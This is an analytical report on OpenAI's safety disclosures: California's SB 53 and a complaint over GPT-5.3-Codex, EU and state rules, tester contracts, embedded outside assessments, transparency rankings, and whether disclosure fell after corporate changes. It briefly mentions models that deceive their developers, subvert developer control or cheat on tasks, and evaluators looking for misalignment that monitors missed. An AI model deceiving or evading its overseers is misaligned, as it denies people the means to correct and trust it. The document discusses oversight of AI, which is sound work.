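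At Seoul, "frontier AI" meant highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. This is a little wider than the White House scope, because it includes models that only equal the best.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 was the first American law to require developers like OpenAI to publish safety documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists its main parts: a published framework for managing risk, more openness about how developers define and assess catastrophic risks, and reports on certain safety incidents. An analysis for the California Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than a 2024 bill the governor vetoed.

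The law gives a numerical definition of "frontier", which the earlier promises left vague. A frontier model is one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about 320 times GPT-3's total. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy such a model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that this applies whatever the developer's revenue. The duty also covers substantially modified versions of existing models, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

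The basic report contains little beyond the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with revenue above $500 million, such as OpenAI, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information meets the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, which OpenAI's own framework does not require.

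Under SB 53, "deployment" includes giving outsiders a model to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or test the model. OpenAI therefore could not postpone a report under the law by distinguishing between customers paying $200 a month and everyone else, as it did in February 2025.

Incident reports, by contrast, go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to file one, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, and the office will start publishing anonymised yearly summaries by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips. If OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face breach, the public would not have seen it. The breach may not have qualified, because the law's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk.

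### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first known test came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated High for hacking. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

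SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have. OpenAI had published a system card for the model, but the Midas Project argued that the company's framework also required safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High in hacking, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

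Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and thought the wording "doesn't look ambiguous". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's highest scores on tests of completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release.

The objection about timing is the hardest to answer. If a developer can decide what its rules mean in the same document that announces a release, it can make almost any release comply. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version with a justification, so OpenAI could have revised its framework a week earlier. Outsiders can't tell much about whether the safeguards were necessary, because that depends on OpenAI's proxy tests and its experts' judgement.

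The complaint has no known outcome. Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and that office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Penalties could reach millions of dollars, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires companies to choose a safety plan, describe it honestly and keep to it.

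The law makes writing a specific framework riskier, since a vague promise is harder to break. But the Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a system card. OpenAI then had to defend its reading of the framework in public.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's rules require much more information than California's, but most of it goes to the regulator. OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The Code's documentation form covers a model's parameter count, design, training process, amount of data, compute and chip time, which is most of what OpenAI declined to reveal about GPT-4. OpenAI has to keep the form up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request, but the public doesn't see it.

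For models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, signatories also send the AI Office a full report on the risks and safeguards. They publish a summary only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The public reliably gets only the training-data summary, which OpenAI has published for GPT-6 Astra and some earlier models.

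This arrangement weakens OpenAI's safety argument for secrecy, because a regulator can examine the compute figure without rivals seeing it. The arrangement gives little help to researchers who want to see the data.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. No American state requires an outsider to check what OpenAI publishes before then.

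### What OpenAI's testers may publish

OpenAI also shares information with selected outsiders, some of whom publish part of it. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. These testers had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI said it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant".

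At the UK's 2023 summit, four developers agreed to let the UK institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Contracts govern what private testers can publish about OpenAI's models. OpenAI published excerpts from some of these contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications, checking for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offers all testers payment, which never depends on the results, and some decline it.

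Under one excerpt, everything a tester produces with a "non-public model" is OpenAI's confidential information. The term covers any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the time the tester wants to publish. Testers mostly work with such snapshots before a launch, and OpenAI never releases many of them. A tester who finds a serious flaw in an early checkpoint therefore needs OpenAI's written permission to describe it, even after the finished model is on sale. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality ends after two years, by which time a model is usually no longer important.

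The first agreement's terms are confidential too, so by default a tester couldn't tell readers about these limits. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them.

METR tried a different method in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI and other companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. It assessed whole companies at a fixed time, whether or not they were about to release anything, so this method can detect dangers from models that are only used internally.

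### The embedded assessments of November 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman then promised, on 12 September 2026, that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that ten days later OpenAI published principles for such work, which included time to fix problems before assessors made them public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that without enough access, resources and influence on decisions, the assessments "may not amount to much".

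OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed.
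- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to Apollo's statement in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how redactions affected its conclusions. That right is a clear improvement on the confidential contracts of 2025.

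Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in more detail. Transluce takes no payment, controls its own report and will list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach was used only internally, so under these terms Transluce could have examined it and warned OpenAI but could not have published what it found.

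Disputes in Transluce's pilot go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will get the unredacted report. This gives the directors information that doesn't come through management, which matters more now that OpenAI has ended its monthly reports to the board. The committee isn't neutral, because the Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, whose secrets are in dispute.

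The public will probably learn the least from Goodfire's work. Goodfire plans to publish some lessons, but Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked more like contract work for OpenAI than an independent assessment.

None of this matches the access an employee has, as Transluce says of its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees from raising concerns about their managers. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and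 that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different promise, the White House accord. OpenAI and five other companies had signed the accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They agreed to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess them, and form board committees to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

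*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will hire their auditors and announce a roadmap for safety controls. They have set no date for the auditors to finish. Of these steps, only the roadmap clearly produces something for the public, since the audits go to the board.

### GPT-4.1 under each rule

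GPT-4.1 shows how much depends on definitions. OpenAI launched it in April 2025 without a system card because it was "not a frontier model".

| Rule | Did it cover GPT-4.1? | What OpenAI would have had to publish if it did |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Only if "current frontier" means July 2023 | Safety tests, limitations, societal risks and adversarial results, at any time |
| Seoul commitments | Probably not | No separate report, but some account of how its framework applied |
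| EU AI Act and Code | Not until August 2027, because the model came out before August 2025 | A training-data summary; perhaps a summary of a safety report |
| SB 53 | No, because the law came later | A report on launch day, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations |
| White House accord | No, because the accord came later | Nothing specific to the model |

OpenAI has the stronger case that the White House commitments did not cover GPT-4.1. When it was released, OpenAI's own reasoning models were well ahead of it in science, and Google and Anthropic had already reported higher scores on the programming test where it did best. But GPT-4.1 clearly beat GPT-4, so if the commitments covered any model better than those available in July 2023, OpenAI kept only part of its promise. The scores it posted a month after the release left out biological weapons and hacking.

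The Seoul definition leads to much the same answer, because GPT-4.1 didn't match the most advanced models overall. OpenAI released version 2 of its framework, which includes a clause on publishing results, a day after it launched GPT-4.1. So OpenAI's silence about the model probably didn't breach anything, though it fell short of what the company had led people to expect.

The EU rules would have changed the result most. They require a training-data summary for every general-purpose model, even one far behind the frontier, so OpenAI's reason for skipping the system card would not have excused it from publishing the summary. They would have required a safety report only if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the public might have seen only a summary of that report.

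Under SB 53, the amount of computation used in training would have determined whether the model was a "frontier model". Selling it through the API would have counted as deployment, so OpenAI would have owed a report on 14 April only if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature acknowledges in *California SB 53* (2025) that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" and that further laws may be necessary.

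OpenAI has never published GPT-4.1's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the law requires the company to publish a safety report on the model. The attorney general could demand the figure in an investigation.

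## What outside scoring of OpenAI's transparency finds

Several research groups score AI companies on how much they disclose, and their results for OpenAI seem to conflict. In the best-known ranking, OpenAI fell from second to fifth among six companies between 2023 and 2025. In another, from August 2026, it scored highest of nine companies.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Each has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns a point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough detail. The indicators fall into three groups: the inputs to a model, such as data, labour and computing; the model itself, including its design, tests and release; and how people use the model and how the company handles misuse.

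The researchers score one main model per company. For OpenAI this was GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and o3 in 2025.

The evidence behind the scores has changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked each company to submit a report answering every indicator, which could include facts the company had never published. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, submitted reports, and the researchers wrote reports for the other six with some help from an AI agent.

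Two researchers independently scored each indicator. They disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores, or about 11 per company, and settled these by discussion. Companies could then object or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A gap of four or five points between two companies may therefore reflect how much effort each put into its answers.

### OpenAI's scores from 2023 to 2025

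The table covers the nine companies that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025. They scored six of them in 2023 as well.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | −1 to −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
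| **OpenAI** | **48** | **49** | **35** | **−14** |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Among the six companies with three scores, Meta came first and OpenAI second in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI came second to last with a score of 35 and Meta came last with 31, as Wan and colleagues report in the paper. On the project's web page, Bommasani and colleagues mistakenly reverse this order, writing that Meta and OpenAI dropped to "5th and 6th". Among all 13 companies in the 2025 edition, OpenAI came seventh.

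OpenAI had already dropped from second to fourth of the six by 2024, although its score rose by a point. Other companies gained more because they disclosed new information in their reports, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. OpenAI disclosed very little that was new. In its 2024 report on GPT-4, Stanford CRFM marks none of the 65 indicators on inputs and the model as a new disclosure. One new disclosure about use was that OpenAI had withdrawn its tool for recognising AI-written text because it was inaccurate, which implied that the company couldn't detect GPT-4's writing. OpenAI earned a point for this because companies can also score by admitting that they have no such tool.

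### How much of the 2025 fall is specific to OpenAI

The indicators became harder to satisfy in 2025. Only nine stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Tests on public benchmarks used to count as repeatable, but a company must now publish the code and prompts. The average score fell from 58 to 41, although the two editions covered different sets of companies.

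OpenAI lost 14 points, while the other eight companies in the table lost between four and five on average. This difference is hard to interpret on its own because the eight companies' changes range from −37 to +31. Amazon, Anthropic and Google are a better comparison because they are also large developers that keep the weights of their main models private. They lost 4.3 points on average, and none lost more than six, so by this measure about ten of OpenAI's 14 points are specific to OpenAI.

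Anthropic's result makes it harder to blame the scoring method for OpenAI's. Companies that don't submit a report usually score much lower than those that do, but Anthropic didn't submit one in 2025 and lost only five points. It earned 33 of the 35 points that OpenAI earned, plus 13 that OpenAI didn't. However, Anthropic was hardly more open than OpenAI about how it builds its models, earning only 3 of the 34 points for inputs.

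The harder questions may still, by chance, have affected OpenAI more than its rivals. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores o3 on each indicator, which shows where OpenAI lost points.

| Group of indicators | GPT-4 (2024) | o3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 7 of 32 | 1 of 34 |
| Model | 20 of 33 | 13 of 30 |
| Use | 22 of 35 | 21 of 36 |

OpenAI lost 13 of the 14 points on inputs and the model. It earned its only point for o3's inputs by naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how websites can block it.

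Three of the lost points were on questions that had hardly changed. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the provider of GPT-4's computing, but did not name one for o3. It had also earned points for describing the stages of GPT-4's training and the purpose of each. For o3, it answered the question about training stages by quoting its launch announcement, which said it had added "an additional order of magnitude" of computing. These three points are the clearest evidence in the Index that OpenAI disclosed less about o3 than about GPT-4.

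OpenAI also stopped describing how it protects the people who label its data. For GPT-4, it had mentioned compulsory breaks and blurred images for those who handle upsetting material. But that answer wouldn't have earned the point in 2025, because the 2025 question also covers pay and location.

OpenAI lost some other points only because the questions changed. It had earned two points for GPT-4 by stating what kinds of input the model accepts and output it produces. The 2025 edition combines these with the model's size, components and architecture into one indicator, and a company must disclose all five. OpenAI lists o3's inputs and outputs in its public documentation but withholds its size and architecture, so it didn't get the point. OpenAI scored zero on all four indicators of basic model information, as did Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

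o3 scores only half a point below GPT-4 on the seven-item checklist, because the checklist does not count details about labour, data filtering or who owned the hardware.

OpenAI did far better on safety. It met three of the five indicators on a model's risks and four of the five on its safeguards, where no company met more. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

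### Three scores for two models

The first two of the three scores are both for GPT-4, so the only comparison between different OpenAI models is between GPT-4 and o3, and the questions changed between those two scores. The comparison shows that OpenAI withdrew some information, but not whether it did so gradually over the two years between the models or all at once. The Index also started too late to cover the drop in disclosure between InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022.

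Scores also depend on which model is assessed. The researchers chose each company's main model in May 2025, so they didn't score GPT-5 or gpt-oss, which both came out that August. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scores transparency with 21 questions based on the EU AI Act's documentation rules. Both gpt-oss models scored 31 out of 42, in an eight-way tie for third among 39 models, compared with an average of 26.9.

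The Index seems to have had no 2026 edition by early December. The paper that Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is the 2025 edition. They expect scores to rise once companies publish the training-data summaries that EU law requires, and they matched their questions on data to the EU's form.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra would probably earn a few points on the 2025 questions, such as those about artificial training data and users' conversations. It would earn none for the amount of data, because the Index requires a figure accurate to one significant digit and OpenAI gave only a minimum.

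### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Developers keep changing their models after release. They may retrain the model itself or change only its safety filters, hidden instructions or router. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such a change a silent update if it materially affects users and the developer doesn't disclose it. The paper's scorecard measures how easily outsiders could notice one.

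It has 29 questions on seven subjects, such as whether customers can choose a fixed version of a model, whether the company publishes a changelog, and whether outsiders can trace safety tests to a particular version. Most questions are worth one point, but those answered with a number of days, such as how much notice customers get before a model is retired, are worth up to three. Questions about retiring models therefore account for up to 12 of the 37 points, while those about tracing safety tests account for seven.

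OpenAI scored the most points of the nine companies, with 23, or 62.2%. The average was 16.4. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored 22, but two of the questions didn't apply to it because it has no comparable chatbot. Its share of the available points was therefore 62.9%, slightly higher than OpenAI's, and at one point Abraham and Bucknall call Cohere the highest scorer.

A single rater did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a quoted passage. A co-author checked whether the passages supported the scores but didn't score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. In the Index, two raters initially disagreed on about one score in ten. The same rate here would mean about three disputed questions per company, enough to change the order of OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic, which got 20 points.

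The scorecard's main finding, which doesn't depend on that order, is that seven of the nine companies publish numerical results from safety tests, but none lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it tested. The dispute over o1 concerned changes before release, but OpenAI can also change a model or the system around it after launch, even if it tested exactly the version it launched.

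Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as their example. Its system card gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for product lines, and doesn't identify the dated version that OpenAI tested. API customers can choose a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't tell ChatGPT users which one the chatbot is running. None of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses this. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through Azure, where its default content filters can make the same model behave differently.

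OpenAI could easily state the dated model version in its system cards. Anthropic came closest to doing this when it said it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, which customers can select. Abraham and Bucknall still gave Anthropic no point for letting outsiders match the served model to the tested one, because outsiders can't verify that the weights, instructions and filters are the same. That standard is stricter than their own definition, which requires only that public information link a model's API response to the right safety document. A company that keeps its weights private couldn't meet the stricter standard just by publishing more. It would need to let an independent auditor inspect its servers, or find a technical way to prove what they run.

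The hosting company Replicate gives each model version a content hash, a code computed from the version's files that changes if the files do. A similar code from OpenAI would help customers notice when a model changes. But outsiders couldn't compute it without the weights, so they would still have to trust OpenAI to report it honestly.

Abraham and Bucknall also count OpenAI among six companies whose terms restrict independent testing. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models to develop competing products but don't mention benchmarking directly, and a court might or might not apply that restriction to a benchmark. Researchers regularly test OpenAI's models anyway, so the restriction seems more of a legal risk than a barrier.

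The scorecard shows that the public documents aren't enough for outsiders to rule out silent updates by OpenAI, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI has made any. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log every change to filters, hidden instructions and routing, and repeat their safety tests if a change shifts a model's abilities or refusals by more than a set amount.

### GPT-5 in the AI Transparency Atlas

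*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for GPT-5, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5. It found that GPT-5 had "the most extensive safety-evaluation sections", while Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting on the system as a whole.

They also built an automated scoring system and ran it on 50 models. It searches the web for documents, and three language models then classify each subject by majority vote as covered in detail, only mentioned or left out. Safety tests, severe risks and safeguards together make up 49% of the score, while data makes up 15%, the model's architecture 4% and hardware 2%. A company can therefore score well by disclosing a lot about safety, even if it discloses little about how its models are built.

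These scores deserve less trust than the other two sets. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, so the system can't have examined each document very closely. The paper describes 23 subsections, but its table of weights lists 36. Mamirov and colleagues name xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta as companies that reach 80%, but not OpenAI, even though they praise GPT-5's safety sections. In the Index, xAI tied for last with 14 points, though that score was for an older model, Grok 3.

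### Why the rankings differ

Eight companies appear in both the 2025 Index and the Silent Updates Scorecard:

| Company | Index, 2025 (out of 100) | Scorecard, 2026 (share of available points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 34% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 54% |
| Google | 41 | 49% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 62% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 41% |
| Meta | 31 | 22% |
| Mistral | 18 | 41% |
| xAI | 14 | 41% |

The two orders have a correlation of only about 0.24, where 1 would mean identical orders. Most of the disagreement comes from AI21 Labs, which is first in one and seventh in the other. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.7. OpenAI is fourth of the eight in the Index and first in the scorecard, so its two rankings conflict much less than "second to last" and "first" suggest.

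The rest of the conflict arises because the scorecard and the Index measure different kinds of disclosure. None of the scorecard's 29 questions concerns a model's size, training data or computing, so OpenAI could withhold all of these details and still get full marks. The Index has 34 indicators on inputs, but only a few on how a company labels and documents new versions. OpenAI earned points for o3 on two of those few, one for a policy on naming and retiring versions and one for a public log of changes. The scorecard and the Index largely agree about OpenAI where they cover the same kinds of disclosure.

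OpenAI also has a commercial reason to do better on the scorecard. Developers who build products on its API need to know when a model will change or disappear, and they may leave if that happens without warning. Few of them need to know how many tokens the model was trained on, though OpenAI's competitors would like to know.

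## Whether the changes coincide with corporate transitions

Outside scores of OpenAI's transparency begin in 2023, too late to show when the company started disclosing less about how it built its models, but OpenAI's own documents can show this. The table below places construction scores, safety documents, publication gaps and framework versions on the same timeline as the corporate transitions.

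| Date | Corporate transition | Construction score (out of 7) | Safety document and publication gap | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | – | GPT-2: 4 | 25-page report follows in November | – |
| March 2019 | Capped-profit company | – | – | – |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | – | – | – |
| May 2020 | – | GPT-3: 6 | About 5 pages within the paper | – |
| March 2022 | – | InstructGPT: 6 | No separate document | – |
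| November 2022 | – | ChatGPT: 1 | No separate document | – |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests several billion dollars more | – | – | – |
| March 2023 | – | GPT-4: 1.5 | 60-page system card, 0 days | – |
| November 2023 | Board dismisses Altman, who returns | – | GPT-4 Turbo: no card | – |
| December 2023 | – | – | – | Beta |
| May 2024 | – | GPT-4o: 1 | Card after 87 days | – |
| April 2025 | – | o3: 1 | o3: 0 days; GPT-4.1: no card | Version 2 |
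| August 2025 | – | GPT-5: 1; gpt-oss-120b: 5 | GPT-5: about 20,000 words, 0 days | – |
| October 2025 | Recapitalization | – | – | – |
| September 2026 | – | GPT-6 Astra: 1.5 | About 30,000 words, 0 days | – |

The next table lists the largest change in each series and the nearest corporate transition, with the board crisis dated from Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023.

| Series | Largest change | Nearest transition | Timing |
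|---|---|---|---|
| Construction score | Falls from 6 to 1 with ChatGPT | Microsoft's investment of January 2023 | 54 days before it |
| Safety evidence | Grows from about 5 pages for GPT-3 to 60 for GPT-4 | Microsoft's investment of January 2023 | 50 days after it |
| Publication gap | Rises from 0 days for GPT-4 to 87 for GPT-4o | Board crisis | 178 days after it |
| Framework | First version appears | Board crisis | 31 days after it |

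Three of the four changes came within six months after a corporate transition. The exception is the decline in what OpenAI disclosed about how it built its models, which is the change people most often blame on the company's structure.

The three matches are weaker than they look, because OpenAI may publish a document long after starting the work behind it. According to the GPT-4 report, OpenAI began recruiting outside testers in August 2022, five months before Microsoft's investment. OpenAI published the first framework 19 days after Altman returned under a new board, which is hardly long enough to write such a policy from scratch. GPT-4o's system card was late because of the model's voice mode. OpenAI had already launched GPT-4 Turbo without a system card under the old board, 11 days before Altman's dismissal.

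The construction scores don't fit the step pattern. The score dropped by five points between InstructGPT and ChatGPT, with no dated transition between them. Across the transitions that did come between two models, it fell only once, by half a point across the board crisis. It rose by two points across the two transitions of 2019, and by half a point each across Microsoft's investment of January 2023 and the recapitalization.

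Leaving ChatGPT out of the comparison would hide the fact that OpenAI never documented the new base model it ran on. Without ChatGPT, part of the pattern would hold, because the score would fall by 4.5 points between InstructGPT and GPT-4, and the January 2023 investment came between those two models.

### One legal form from GPT-3 to GPT-5

GPT-3, InstructGPT, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all came from the capped-profit company that OpenAI created in March 2019 and replaced in October 2025. OpenAI had the same legal form when it published GPT-3's parameter count as when it refused to publish GPT-4's. A change of legal form therefore can't have caused the break in disclosure, whether the break came with ChatGPT or with GPT-4. The last such change came more than three and a half years before the break, and the next came more than two and a half years after it.

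The change of corporate form probably led to more secrecy, but slowly. It let OpenAI take investors' money, which paid for the computing that produced models worth keeping secret. Without it, OpenAI might never have built GPT-4. But the date of the break is not evidence for this account, which would have fitted a break in 2020 or 2025 equally well.

OpenAI had about 100 employees when it announced its capped-profit company, and it wrote that "our day-to-day work is not changing". It planned to concentrate on new AI technologies, "not commercial products". By the time of GPT-4, it was still a capped-profit company but had a popular commercial product.

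The board crisis is also a poor explanation, partly because it came after GPT-4. Mollman (2023) reported that Sutskever, who had publicly defended keeping GPT-4's details secret, was on the board that dismissed Altman. There is little reason to think the two sides were fighting over whether to publish parameter counts, and OpenAI kept withholding them afterwards.

### Microsoft's money or ChatGPT's success

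That leaves two obvious candidates for the silence in the GPT-4 report: Microsoft's investment and the success of ChatGPT.

ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 and Microsoft invested in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, both after much of the work on GPT-4. OpenAI was already recruiting testers in August 2022. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions six months of repeated safety training, which would have begun around mid-September if it ended at the model's release on 14 March 2023. Neither the launch nor the investment can have had much influence on how OpenAI built GPT-4, but OpenAI could decide what to write about it until the release.

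OpenAI published the post that launched ChatGPT before the investment and before anyone knew the product would succeed, so neither explains why the post left out details. OpenAI may already have been negotiating with Microsoft and holding back details in anticipation, but the dates alone can't show that.

Timing can't show whether commercial success or Microsoft's investment led OpenAI to withhold details about GPT-4, since ChatGPT's launch, the investment and the GPT-4 report all fell within 104 days. Other evidence points to commercial success. OpenAI named competition as a reason for withholding the details, and ChatGPT had just shown competitors how much such a product might be worth. Microsoft's money seems a less likely cause, because Microsoft had also invested a billion dollars in 2019, and OpenAI's next main paper, on GPT-3, gave more detail about how the model was built than the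 GPT-2 paper had.

Microsoft's interests had changed since 2019. By February 2023 it was running its Bing chatbot on an early version of GPT-4, so it had its own product to protect. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's January 2023 investment, it wrote that the money would let it "continue our independent research" and mentioned no condition about publishing, though such a condition could easily have stayed private.

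A third explanation, that OpenAI had become a business selling access to its models, fits better than either, although that change has no single date. OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, shortly after the GPT-3 paper, and never published a paper on GPT-3.5, the next base model in the series. This explanation also fits the two releases of August 2025. OpenAI gave gpt-oss away and documented it fairly well, while it sold access to GPT-5 and disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model.

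Microsoft's money could still have contributed to this. Its 2021 investment is a more plausible reason for the missing GPT-3.5 paper than its January 2023 investment, because it came after the GPT-3 paper and before GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022.

A weakness of the commercial explanation is that it was chosen after the fact. OpenAI became a business over several years, so almost any fall in disclosure after 2020 would seem to support the explanation.

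### How often a random break would fall near a transition

Suppose that disclosure had dropped on a random day between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-5. The chance that the drop would fall in the six months after some transition can be worked out from the dates:

1. The whole period, from 14 February 2019 to 7 August 2025, is 2,366 days.
2. The six months after the creation of the capped-profit company overlap with the six months after Microsoft's first investment. Together they run from 11 March 2019 to 22 January 2020, or 317 days.
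3. The six months after the investment of January 2023 are 181 days, and the six months after Altman's dismissal are 182.
4. The total is 680 days, and 680 ÷ 2,366 is about 29%.

Whether the changes coincide with corporate transitions depends on which transitions count and whether a drop in disclosure shortly before one also counts. Such a drop arguably should count, because companies plan transitions in advance. The last months before the October 2025 recapitalization then have to be included too.

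| Window | Share of the period covered |
|---|---|
| Six months after any transition | 29% |
| Six months before or after any transition | 47% |
| Six months after a Microsoft investment only | 15% |
| Six months after a change of legal form only | 8% |

A drop in disclosure can become visible only when OpenAI releases something, so it may be better to count releases than days. Excluding gpt-oss, OpenAI released nine main models from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Two of them, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, came out in the six months after a transition (22%). Including the six months before a transition adds ChatGPT and GPT-5, for a total of four (44%). Both percentages are close to the shares of days that fall in the same periods.

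These shares limit how much a match can prove. Even if every transition were certain to cause a drop within six months, a drop in that window would be only about 3.5 times as likely under that theory as under chance (1 ÷ 0.29). With windows on both sides, the figure is about two. A match therefore supports the theory only slightly, and much less than seeing the two events side by side on a timeline tends to suggest.

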